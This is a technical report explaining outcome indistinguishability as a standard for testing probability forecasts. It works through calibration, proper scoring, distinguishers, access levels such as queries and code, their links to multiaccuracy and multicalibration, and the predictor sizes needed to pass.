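# Outcome indistinguishability: testing probability forecasts when the true probabilities are unknown

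## What a forecast probability claims, and why it cannot be checked directly

Outcome indistinguishability is a standard for judging probability forecasts. A forecaster, such as a doctor, a formula or a machine-learning model, gives each of many events a probability between 0 and 1. Each event then either happens or doesn't, so its outcome can't be compared directly with a forecast like 0.7. To get outcomes that can be compared, a computer uses the forecaster's probability for each event to draw a simulated outcome. The forecaster passes if a set of testers cannot tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

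In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid set out a standard called calibration. It requires, for example, that about 30% of the events a forecaster puts at 30% happen. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposed a newer, stronger standard based on the idea of indistinguishability from cryptography and complexity theory.

### One forecast, one outcome

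Suppose a doctor puts a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years at 70%, and five years later the patient is alive. That outcome is consistent with the 70% forecast, but also with a forecast of 40% or 99%. The patient's death would have been consistent with the 70% forecast too, since it left a 30% chance of death. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

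The outcome does provide a little evidence. Survival is more likely if the chance was 90% than if it was 70%, in the ratio 9 to 7, so it should move an observer slightly toward 90%. But nobody can rerun the same five years of a person's life to collect more evidence.

The 70% forecast could instead mean that 70 in 100 patients like this one survive. Dwork and colleagues accept this reading when the forecaster works from a coarse description, such as the patient's age and the shape of the tumour's boundary, because many patients share that description and someone can count the survivors. The reading fails when the description includes a whole genome, because each patient's description is then unique.

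Even before that point, the answer depends on what "like this one" means. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know Sam's risk of dying within twelve months. The insurer can find people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and count the deaths among them. Matching on other variables gives a different number, and adding more variables shrinks the group until only Sam is left. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

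When Angelina Jolie explained her preventive double mastectomy in 2013, she wrote that doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid tentatively traces the figure to a genetic-testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That figure describes a group and may not be Jolie's own risk. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) treats it as a fallacy to apply a group's risk to a member when membership is the only ground for doing so. Anyone who wants to apply it needs a reason to use this group rather than another that contains the same person.

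### Cases, predictors and true probabilities

A *case* is one thing to forecast, together with the description $x$ that the forecaster receives. A *predictor* is a rule $p$ that gives each case a probability $p(x)$ that the event happens. The *outcome* $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The *true probability* $p^*(x)$ is the chance of the event given everything in $x$.

The value of $p^*$ depends on how the patient is described. If the doctor orders a gene test and adds the result to the description, the same patient may have a different $p^*$. Perhaps each patient's description already determines whether they survive, and people lack the knowledge or computing power to work it out. In that case $p^*(x)$ is 0 or 1 for every patient. Dwork and colleagues stress that observers who see only outcomes cannot tell whether this is so.

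Nobody observes $p^*$, and one can reasonably doubt that it belongs in the theory. Dawid's 1982 paper does without it, comparing forecasts of rain only with whether it rained. The computer scientists keep it as a modelling device. They model cases and outcomes as draws from a fixed but unknown distribution, and $p^*(x)$ is the conditional probability that $y = 1$ given $x$. This commits them to very little about how the world works, and it lets them state exactly what a forecaster would ideally get right.

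That ideal is *accuracy*: closeness of the predictor's probabilities to the true ones, as measured by the average of $(p(x) - p^*(x))^2$ over cases. (In machine learning the word often means the share of correct yes-or-no answers. Here it never does.)

### Scoring against outcomes

Because $p^*$ is unknown, scores compare forecasts with outcomes. The most common score is the *squared loss*, $(y - p)^2$, where lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

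The other name for this is the Brier score, after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, announcing something other than what they believed because it would score better. The paper works through ten real forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's average squared loss was about 0.095. Announcing 0.3 every time, which is the best that any constant forecast could have done, would have cost 0.21. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, since the original formula also counts the error on "no rain".)

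A short calculation shows why squared loss is hard to play. Suppose the event has chance $q$ and the forecaster announces $p$. The expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the term before it is zero only at $p = q$. So a forecaster who believes $q$ does best by announcing $q$. A *proper loss* is a scoring rule whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If every other report gives a strictly higher expected loss, as here, the loss is strictly proper.

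Many sensible-looking scores fail this requirement. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, $|y - p|$. Forecasting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42, while forecasting 1 gives 0.30, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the requirement to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. They also point out that although properness guarantees that the true probabilities score best on average, two proper losses can still rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, and more data won't settle the disagreement.

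Now apply the same calculation to every case, with $p^*(x)$ in the place of $q$, and average over cases and outcomes (written $\mathbb{E}$):

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(x) - p^*(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p^*(x)(1 - p^*(x))\big].$$

The first term on the right is the predictor's inaccuracy. The second is the loss that would remain even for someone who announced $p^*$ itself, because the description doesn't fully determine the outcome. This second term is the same for every predictor, so if two predictors face the same cases, the one with the lower expected squared loss is closer to the true probabilities.

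The absolute level is harder to interpret, because a long record of forecasts and outcomes gives a good estimate of the left-hand side, and so of the sum on the right, but not of either term in that sum. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 might operate in either of two worlds. In the first, taken from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026), half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. In the second, every case has a true probability of 0.5.

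| World | Inaccuracy | Loss that would remain anyway | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| True probability 0.5 throughout | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The predictor's loss is the same in both worlds, though its probabilities are badly wrong for everyone in the first and exactly right for everyone in the second. In an example this small, anyone who can see the two kinds of description could sort the cases and find out which world it is. With rich descriptions that never recur, this is no longer possible, for reasons that need a longer argument. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate the practical problem with a classifier that has a Brier score of 0.15 and whose probabilities might be the best possible or might be poor. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*,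 write of the two parts of the loss that "we have no way of knowing how large each of these are."

### Calibration

Calibration asks for less than accuracy, and outcomes can test it. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives probability $v$, the event happens in a share $v$ of them, and this holds for every value $v$ that it uses. Checking takes only counting. Here are two invented predictors for the same 200 patients, of whom 120 survived:

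| Predictor | Forecast | Patients | Survivors | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.7 | 80 | 56 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |

A group of outcomes can therefore refute a forecast probability even though no single outcome can. Of the 80 patients given a 0.7 chance of survival, about 56 should survive, and chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about eight. If only 30 had survived, nobody would defend the 0.7. Meteorologists were making tables like this well before 1982. Brier's paper includes one for 85 rain forecasts, with advice that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

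Suppose someone makes a forecast every day, learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and assigns probabilities that obey the ordinary laws of probability. Dawid proved that this person must believe, with probability 1, that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. If the forecasts turn out to be miscalibrated, then something has happened that was almost impossible according to the forecaster's own probabilities. This discredits the forecasts without any reference to $p^*$.

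Passing a calibration test doesn't make a predictor useful. Predictor B in the table gives every patient the same forecast, the *base rate*, which is the overall share of patients who survive. B is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which patients need the aggressive treatment. Squared loss does distinguish the two predictors. A's average loss over the 200 patients is 0.184 and B's is 0.24. If the shares in the table are the long-run ones, the whole gap of 0.056 is a difference in accuracy. Dawid noted the base-rate forecaster in 1982 as a reason to treat calibration as only a minimum requirement.

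One can say exactly which part of inaccuracy a calibration table misses. Let $c(x)$ be the share of events among all the cases that receive the same forecast as $x$. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's decomposition then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - p^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(c - p^*)^2\big].$$

The first part is miscalibration, which someone with enough outcomes can estimate and even repair, for example by announcing 0.6 wherever the predictor said 0.8. The second part, the *grouping loss*, comes from cases that share a forecast but differ in their true probabilities. Relabelling the forecasts can't remove it, because two cases with the same forecast always get the same new one. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6. The people who receive it might form two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has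 cancer and another in which 20% do. The average is then 0.6, but the score is off by 0.4 for everyone. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also collect passages from the research literature that mistake a calibrated score for the true probability.

Calibration is still worth having, because it makes a forecast safe to act on for someone who has nothing else to go by. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and getting caught without one in the rain means a loss of 0.9, so the best policy is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Someone who follows this policy with calibrated forecasts has exactly the average loss that the forecasts predict. With a base-rate forecast of 0.3, they carry the umbrella every day and lose 0.07 on average. They can't do better using that forecast alone, but a better forecast could let them leave the umbrella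 at home on some dry days.

### Looking at more than the forecast

A calibration check groups cases only by the forecast they received. It can be made stricter by also checking subsets of cases chosen by other features. Dawid's 2014 paper describes a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster always says 50%, and another always correctly says 100% or 0%. Both are calibrated over all days. But if a tester looks only at the odd-numbered days, when it always rains, the first forecaster's 50% is wrong, while the second forecaster still passes.

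Outcome indistinguishability is a much stricter test. For each case, a computer draws a *simulated outcome*, which is 1 with probability $p(x)$ and 0 otherwise. A tester then sees the case with either its real outcome or a simulated one, and may use anything in the case's description to try to tell which it is. If a forecaster always says 50% but it rains on every odd day, simulated rain would fall on only about half of the odd days, and a tester who knows the date would notice the difference.

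The rest of this report explains what we can conclude about a predictor when no tester in a stated collection can tell its simulated outcomes from the real ones, and what we still can't know about its accuracy.

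## How the test works: real outcomes against simulated ones

One round of the test has five steps.

1. Draw a case $x$ at random.
2. Look up its real outcome $y$.
3. Draw a simulated outcome $\tilde{y}$ using the forecast $p(x)$.
4. Show a distinguisher the case together with one of the two outcomes, without revealing which.
5. Write down whether the distinguisher answers 0 or 1.

The distinguisher's *advantage* is the difference, over many rounds, between how often it outputs 1 on real outcomes and how often it outputs 1 on simulated outcomes. Both kinds of round draw cases from the same population, so any lasting difference must come from the outcomes.

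Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 if the patient is over 80 and survived, and 0 otherwise. If it outputs 1 in 6% of the rounds with real outcomes and in 9% of the rounds with simulated ones, its advantage is 0.03, and the predictor overestimates survival among patients over 80.

A good predictor's simulated outcomes should lead a distinguisher to answer 1 at the same rate as real outcomes do, whatever that rate is. An answer of 1 isn't a guess that the outcome is real, and more 1s are not better. Dwork and colleagues contrast this with the older forecasting literature, where researchers design tests that a good forecaster should pass as often as possible. They describe a distinguisher that looks at many cases at once, estimates how often the event happens in each of two groups, and answers 1 more often the closer the two rates are. If the groups really differ a lot, a good predictor's simulated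 outcomes should produce few 1s.

### The definition

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a class of distinguishers and let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number, the tolerance. A predictor is $(\mathcal{A}, \varepsilon)$-outcome-indistinguishable if, for every distinguisher $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\Big|\Pr[A(x, y) = 1] - \Pr[A(x, \tilde{y}) = 1]\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

In this basic version, the distinguisher sees one case and one outcome. Stronger versions also show it the forecast, or let it query the predictor or read the predictor's code.

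The meaning of a pass depends on which distinguishers $\mathcal{A}$ contains. If the only one answers 1 whenever the event happened, every predictor with the right overall average passes, including one that gives everybody the base rate. At the other extreme, $\mathcal{A}$ might contain a distinguisher for every possible set of cases, which answers 1 if the case is in the set and the event happened. Dwork and colleagues point out that only predictors close to the true probabilities can pass against that class. But 1,000 distinct cases have $2^{1000}$ subsets, and most of them can't be described much more briefly than by listing their members. A practical test therefore has to use a class somewhere in between.

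The tolerance matters most for small groups, because an advantage is an average over all cases. Suppose a predictor's forecasts are 0.3 too high for a group that makes up 2% of the population. The distinguisher "in the group, and it happened" then has an advantage of $0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006$, so the predictor passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the smallest group is a share $\gamma$ of the population, the tolerance has to be $\alpha\gamma$ or less to keep the average error within every group below $\alpha$.

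The definition doesn't mention $p^*$. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, also drop the assumption that cases and outcomes come from a fixed distribution. Cases arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose both the cases and the outcomes. They sum a distinguisher's values on the real sequence, subtract the sum expected if the outcomes had been drawn from the forecaster's probabilities, and require the difference, divided by the number of rounds, to go to zero. On this view, a forecaster proposes a model of how the outcomes are generated, and the model stands as long as no test in a set specified beforehand refutes it.

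### Why nothing needs to be simulated

For yes-or-no outcomes the definition has a much simpler form. Since $y$ is either 0 or 1, any distinguisher's answer satisfies

$$A(x, y) = A(x, 0) + y\,\big[A(x, 1) - A(x, 0)\big].$$

Write $w(x)$ for the bracket. It is 1 if the distinguisher answers 1 only when the event happened, −1 if it answers 1 only when the event didn't happen, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference to its answer. Now average over real outcomes, average over simulated ones, and subtract. The term $A(x, 0)$ appears in both averages and cancels, which leaves

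$$\mathbb{E}[A(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[A(x, \tilde{y})] = \mathbb{E}\big[w(x)(y - \tilde{y})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[w(x)(y - p(x))\big].$$

The last step holds because the simulated outcomes for a case average to $p(x)$ by construction. An advantage is therefore a weighted average of the differences between outcomes and forecasts, and we can compute it without simulating any outcomes. Skipping the simulation also reduces noise. If the forecasts are right, $y - \tilde{y}$ has twice the variance of $y - p(x)$, so the test with simulated outcomes requires about twice as many cases for the same precision.

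*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) allows distinguishers to flip coins before answering. A distinguisher could answer 1 with probability 0.4 if the event happened and always answer 0 if it didn't, which gives a weight of 0.4. With coin flips, $w(x)$ can take any value between −1 and 1, and choosing a class of distinguishers amounts to choosing a class of weight functions.

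Real outcomes average to $p^*(x)$, so the advantage also equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)(p^*(x) - p(x))\big].$$

Nobody can compute this form, but it shows what a small advantage could mean. The predictor's errors might be small, or they might be large but of opposite signs, so that they cancel under this particular $w$.

The simplification depends on the outcome being yes or no, because a single number, the chance of a 1, then describes its whole distribution. Farina and Perdomo consider forecasts of how much it will rain in each of the 50 US states. A model could get every state's average right and still treat the rain in Massachusetts and Rhode Island as independent, although a storm that reaches one usually reaches the other. A distinguisher that multiplies the two amounts together would detect this error, which checking averages state by state would miss.

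### Three forecasters

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 500 of kind A and 500 of kind B. The event happens in 400 of the A cases (80%) and 100 of the B cases (20%). Each case's description includes its kind. Forecaster 1 ignores the kind and always says 50%. Forecaster 2 says 80% for A and 20% for B. Forecaster 3 exaggerates the difference between the kinds, saying 95% for A and 5% for B.

The table gives the share of rounds in which each of three distinguishers answers 1.

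| The distinguisher answers 1 if | Real outcomes | Simulated from forecaster 1 (always 50%) | Simulated from forecaster 2 (80% and 20%) | Simulated from forecaster 3 (95% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it happened | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| kind A and it happened | 40% | 25% | 40% | 47.5% |
| kind A and it happened, or kind B and it didn't | 80% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

A test that uses only whether the event happened has no advantage against any of the three forecasters, because all three have the right overall average. Forecaster 3's forecasts are 0.15 too high for kind A and 0.15 too low for kind B, and the errors cancel.

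The distinguisher "kind A and it happened" outputs 1 on 40% of the real outcomes. It outputs 1 on 25% of the outcomes simulated from forecaster 1, since half the cases are of kind A and half of those get a simulated 1. Its advantage is therefore 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The weight function gives the same number without simulation. The weight $w$ is 1 for kind A and 0 for kind B, and $y - p$ is 0.5 in 400 of the A cases and −0.5 in the other 100. These sum to 150, which is 0.15 per case over all 1,000 cases. For forecaster 3 the same calculation gives −0.075, which is negative because the event happens less often in kind A than the forecasts imply.

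The distinguisher in the bottom row weights kind A by 1 and kind B by −1, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Its advantage is 0.30 against forecaster 1 and 0.15 against forecaster 3. No distinguisher that uses only the kind and the outcome can do better. Against forecaster 2, every such distinguisher has an advantage of zero because $y - p$ averages to zero within each kind.

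Whether a forecaster passes at a tolerance of, say, 0.05 depends on the class of distinguishers. Forecaster 2 passes against all distinguishers that see the kind, and the other two fail.

The test can be run without seeing the predictor's probabilities, as long as one can sample outcomes from it. For instance, a company may let customers draw answers from its model without publishing the probabilities. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, need only such samples. They take cases that weren't used to train the predictor and draw a second outcome from it for each case's description. Then they train an ordinary classifier on part of these data to distinguish real pairs of description and outcome from simulated ones. This is usually easier than the original prediction task, since the classifier only has to find some difference. On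 the remaining data, they compute how often a randomly chosen simulated pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real pair. A result of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart, and 1 means it always can.

In the running example, the best possible distinguisher would give a result of 0.65 for forecaster 1, 0.5 for forecaster 2 and 0.575 for forecaster 3, with ties counting as half. Chen and Lei offer their method as a replacement for counting how often a classifier's best guess is right. That count can't separate forecasters 2 and 3, because both would guess "yes" for kind A and "no" for kind B and be right 80% of the time.

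### Calibration as a version of the test

Now suppose the distinguisher is given only the forecast and the outcome, not the case. Forecaster 1 always forecasts 0.5, and the outcome is 1 half the time whether it is real or simulated, so no rule gives the distinguisher an advantage. Forecaster 2 also passes. Forecaster 3 fails, because the event happens in only 80% of the cases with a forecast of 95%.

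A calibration table would give the same results, and Gopalan and Hu prove that the agreement is exact. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if the pairs $(p(x), y)$ and $(p(x), \tilde{y})$ have the same distribution. Both pairs use the same cases, so the forecasts have the same distribution in each. Among cases with forecast $v$, a share $v$ of the simulated outcomes are 1 by construction. The two distributions therefore match if and only if, for every $v$, a share $v$ of the real outcomes in those cases are also 1, which is the definition of perfect calibration.

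Let $c(x)$ again be the share of events among all cases that receive the same forecast as $x$. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, $\mathbb{E}\,|c(x) - p(x)|$, which is the average gap between this share and the forecast. It equals the *total variation distance* between the distributions of real and simulated forecast-outcome pairs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of pairs. For any such set, there is a distinguisher that answers 1 on exactly those pairs, so the expected calibration error is the largest advantage that any distinguisher can have if it sees only the forecast and the outcome.

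Gopalan and Hu show that the two quantities are equal. When the weight depends only on the forecast, the advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(p(x))(y - p(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[w(p(x))(c(x) - p(x))\big].$$

The weighted average of the gaps is largest when the weight is 1 where the event happens more often than forecast and −1 where it happens less often. Every gap then counts as positive, and the average is the expected calibration error, which is 0.15 for forecaster 3. The distinguisher that achieves this value answers 1 whenever the outcome goes against the forecast, which happens in 20% of real cases and 5% of simulated ones.

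A forecaster who passes this version of the test can be less accurate than one who fails it. Forecaster 1 passes with a squared loss of 0.25, while forecaster 3 fails with 0.1825. (Forecaster 2 has the lowest loss, 0.16.)

Expected calibration error can also jump when the forecasts barely change, as Gopalan and Hu illustrate with a similar example. Suppose forecaster 1 starts saying 50.1% for kind A and 49.9% for kind B. Few users of the forecasts would notice, but the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.299. A distinguisher given only the forecast can now tell the kinds apart, and so use the large error that was already there.

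One remedy is to exclude distinguishers whose output changes so sharply. *Smooth calibration error* allows only weight functions that change no faster than the forecast does. The weights at 50.1% and 49.9% can then differ by at most 0.002, so the altered forecaster has an error of about 0.0003. This small error seems to better describe someone whose forecasts have barely moved, but it doesn't show that the new forecasts carry information, even though relabelling 50.1% as 80% and 49.9% as 20% would turn forecaster 1 into forecaster 2.

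### The debt to cryptography

Outcome indistinguishability builds on *computational indistinguishability*, an idea Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao introduced in the early 1980s. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm outputs 1 almost equally often on samples from either of them. As the samples get longer, the difference has to shrink faster than one over any polynomial in their length. Gopalan and Hu trace the idea further back, to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages.

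The best-known application is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches, say, 128 random bits into a million bits that look random. It can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, so its output is statistically far from a million coin flips. Someone with unlimited computing power could detect the difference by trying every starting value. If the generator is good, no feasible program can, and its output works as well as real coin flips for practical purposes.

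In its basic form, outcome indistinguishability applies the same comparison to pairs that share the case and differ only in the outcome. Cryptographers had already studied a very similar problem, that of deciding when a few leaked bits about a secret are harmless. One answer is that they are harmless if a simple program could have faked them. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) observe in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* that for a single leaked bit this is the forecasting problem. The secret corresponds to the case, the leaked bit to the outcome, and the faking program to the predictor. One pseudorandom generator can withstand all efficient distinguishers, including many that run far longer than the generator does, but they use the parallel to prove that no small predictor can do the same for every process that might produce the outcomes.

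Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, show that a weaker result does hold. For any process, however complicated, and any fixed tolerance, some predictor of moderate size passes against distinguishers polynomially larger than itself, for example the square of its size. They found this implicit in a theorem from the 2020 paper. It doesn't contradict the limit, because the order of the choices is different. One first decides how much larger than the predictor the distinguishers may be, and then finds a predictor to suit. The tolerance is also much looser than in cryptography, since it stays at a fixed value such as 0.01 instead of shrinking towards zero.

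A pseudorandom generator imitates randomness with a program that is deterministic apart from its short random seed. The most important difference is that a predictor uses coin flips to imitate a process that may follow complicated laws with no randomness in them. Dwork and colleagues call this process, which produces the real outcomes, Nature.

"Outcome Indistinguishability" gives the example of a Nature in which the event is certain for half of all cases and impossible for the rest, but no efficient procedure can tell from a case's description which half it belongs to. A predictor that says 50% for everyone is wrong by 0.5 in every case, yet no efficient distinguisher can tell its simulated outcomes from the real ones with more than a negligible advantage. The paper describes 50% as the best prediction that limited computing power allows.

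Forecaster 2 could be in a similar position. The event may have been certain in 400 of the A cases and impossible in the other 100, which would leave every number in the table the same. But if those 400 cases share some mark in their descriptions, the distinguisher "marked, and it happened" would output 1 on 40% of real outcomes and only 32% of outcomes simulated from forecaster 2, an advantage of 0.08.

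## What the tester may see: outcomes, predictions, queries or code

In the basic test, a distinguisher sees a case and an outcome and learns nothing else about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues also define three stricter tests that reveal more. Their example is a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years under a given treatment. The board receives old patient files, each with either the real outcome or one simulated from the program's forecast, and the program passes if the board can't tell the difference. What the board can find out about the program depends on the version of the test:

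- *No access*: the board gets only the files and the outcomes.
- *Sample access*: each file also shows the program's forecast for that patient.
- *Query access* (the paper's term is oracle access): the board can also run the program on any other patient, real or invented.
- *Code access*: the board can read the program's full code.

The forecasts, query results and code are the same whether the outcome is real or simulated, so on their own they can't reveal which it is. They help the board decide which patients to compare. A distinguisher's advantage is the average of $w(x)(y - p(x))$, and with more access the weight $w(x)$ can also depend on the patient's own forecast, the forecasts for similar patients, or the program's code.

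For any one program, the patient's file determines all of these, so a board with its own copy of the program could work them out without special access. Access matters because the distinguishers are limited in size, and a small one usually can't contain a copy of the program.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose every patient has an even chance of surviving, but the program forecasts 90% for half of them and 10% for the rest, according to some scrambled function of the file. (Dwork and colleagues use a more extreme version, with forecasts of 0 and 1.) In any group the board can easily identify, such as women over 60, about half the patients get each forecast. The average forecast is therefore about 50%, which is correct, and a board with no access to the forecasts finds nothing wrong. A board that sees the forecasts can answer 1 when the forecast is 90% and the patient survived.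 It gives this answer for 25% of real outcomes and 45% of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.20.

Queries can reveal errors that cancel out among patients with the same forecast. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients get a 70% forecast of survival, and 280 of them survived, which matches the forecast. The board changes the postcode in each of these 400 files and runs the program again. The forecast drops sharply for 200 of the patients. Only 120 of these survived, compared with 160 of the other 200. The distinguisher "forecast 70%, sensitive to postcode, and survived" outputs 1 for 120 real outcomes and about 140 simulated ones, an advantage of 0.02 over all 1,000 patients.

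The drop in the forecast counts against the program only because the outcomes don't match the forecasts. A drop alone wouldn't be a fault, since living near a good hospital may help. A board with sample access could run the same comparison if it could use the files to identify the people whose forecasts depend on the postcode, but that may be difficult.

The code can show how the program calculated a forecast. Suppose the program makes one estimate from scans and another from blood tests, and reports only the average. A forecast of 50% could come from two estimates of 50%, or from one of 90% and one of 10%. A board that reads the code can recover both estimates and check whether patients with conflicting estimates survive half the time. Someone with query access might eventually find a problem with these patients' forecasts, but would have to guess what to look for.

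The timing of the queries also matters. Suppose the board can run the program as often as it likes, but only before it sees the file, and can keep only $t$ bits of notes. Dwork and colleagues prove that such a board has no more power than one with sample access. Each of the $2^t$ possible sets of notes can be built into an ordinary sample-access distinguisher, and a program that passes against all of these distinguishers also passes against the board. The extra power of query access therefore comes entirely from queries chosen in response to the case. Early queries can still save a lot of work. Twenty bits of notes correspond to about a million distinguishers, and the board can use the queries to choose among them.

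If a board examines 100 files together, its advantage is at most 100 times what a similar board could achieve with one file. Replacing the 100 real outcomes with simulated ones, one at a time, changes the board's rate of answering 1 by some total amount, so the average replacement accounts for a hundredth of that change. A board with query access and a stock of real files can recreate any one of these replacements using a single new file. A program that passes the single-file test at a tolerance of 0.001 therefore passes the 100-file test at 0.1.

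### Turning distinguishers into groups

The tests with no access and with sample access match two standards from earlier research on algorithmic fairness, multiaccuracy and multicalibration respectively. A predictor is *multiaccurate* for a collection of groups, with error $\alpha$, if the average forecast in every group is within $\alpha$ of the share of cases in that group in which the event happens. It is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated, up to a similar error, within every group.

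Multiaccuracy corresponds to no access. Let $g(S)$ be the gap between the average forecast and the event rate in a group $S$. As in the previous section, the distinguisher "in $S$, and it happened" has an advantage equal to the group's share of the population times $g(S)$. If the smallest group's share is $\gamma$, a tolerance of $\alpha\gamma$ therefore keeps every gap below $\alpha$.

To go the other way, start with any distinguisher $A$ that doesn't flip coins. Let $S_1$ be the set of cases for which $A$ answers 1 if the event happened, and let $S_0$ be the set for which it answers 1 if the event didn't happen. A case can belong to both sets or to neither. An error in the forecast chance of the event is also an equally large error, with the opposite sign, in the chance that it doesn't happen. The advantage is therefore at most

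$$\Pr[x \in S_1] \cdot g(S_1) + \Pr[x \in S_0] \cdot g(S_0).$$

If both gaps are at most $\varepsilon/2$, the advantage is at most $\varepsilon$.

We can check the bound on Forecaster 3 from the previous section. The distinguisher "kind A and it happened, or kind B and it didn't" has kind A as $S_1$ and kind B as $S_0$. Forecaster 3 was off by 0.15 for each kind, and each kind made up half the cases, so the bound is $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.15$, which equals the distinguisher's advantage.

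The translation also preserves complexity. A simple distinguisher produces simple groups, because one can check whether a case belongs to $S_1$ by running $A$ on it once with the outcome set to 1. Simple groups likewise produce simple distinguishers.

The same argument works for multicalibration if we split each group $S$ into cells, one for each forecast value $v$. The distinguisher for a cell answers 1 if the case is in $S$, the forecast is $v$ and the event happened. This requires sample access, because the distinguisher needs the forecast as an input. Conversely, each distinguisher gives two groups for every value $v$, one for each outcome. Each group contains the cases for which the distinguisher would answer 1 given that forecast and outcome.

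Some cells may contain almost nobody, and no reasonable amount of data could check them. Dwork and colleagues therefore round the forecasts to $m$ values and exempt very small cells, so that the exempt cells make up at most a share $\alpha$ of any group. A cell with a share $\alpha/m$ of the smallest group contains $\alpha\gamma/m$ of the population. To keep the error in such a cell below $\alpha$, the tolerance has to be $\alpha^2\gamma/m$. With ten forecast values, groups of at least 10% of the population and an allowed error of 0.1, that is 0.0001. Multiaccuracy with the same groups and the same error needs only 0.01. (Going from multicalibration back to sample access is cheaper: an error of $\varepsilon/4$ is small enough for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$.)

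Weighting each cell's error by the cell's size would relax the definition, but it would also let a predictor pass by scattering people at random over many forecast values, making every cell so small that its error hardly counted.

### What it costs to pass

Dwork and colleagues also ask how large a predictor has to be to pass, measuring size by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes the forecasts. Suppose each distinguisher has at most $s$ gates. One can build a passing predictor by starting with a forecast of 50% for everyone and correcting the forecasts whenever some distinguisher has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. This takes at most a constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$ corrections for every kind of access, but the kind of access determines how much each correction adds to the circuit.

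With no access or sample access, a correction requires two copies of the successful distinguisher, one for each possible outcome, and some arithmetic. Together these add at most about $3s$ gates.

With query access, the distinguisher may consult the current predictor up to $q$ times. The new predictor has to do this work itself, so it needs a copy of the old one for every query. If the old one has $s_t$ gates, the new one has at most

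$$s_{t+1} \le 3s + (2q+1)\,s_t.$$

The circuit's size now multiplies with each correction. With $q = 10$, ten corrections could make the circuit more than ten trillion times the size of a distinguisher, compared with about 30 times for sample access.

With code access, the predictor can become even larger if the distinguishers can grow as some fixed power of the length of the code. Each correction can then raise the predictor's size to a power. If each correction squares the size, ten corrections raise it to the power 1,024.

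| Access | Effect of one correction on size | Size that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| None, or forecasts only | Adds up to $3s$ gates | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Up to $q$ queries | Multiplies it by about $2q+1$ | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code | Raises it to a fixed power | $s^{2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

Code access requires such a large predictor only if the distinguishers can do a great deal with the code. If the distinguishers' size grows no faster than roughly the square root of the code's length, they can't read all of the code, and a predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^4)$ is enough.

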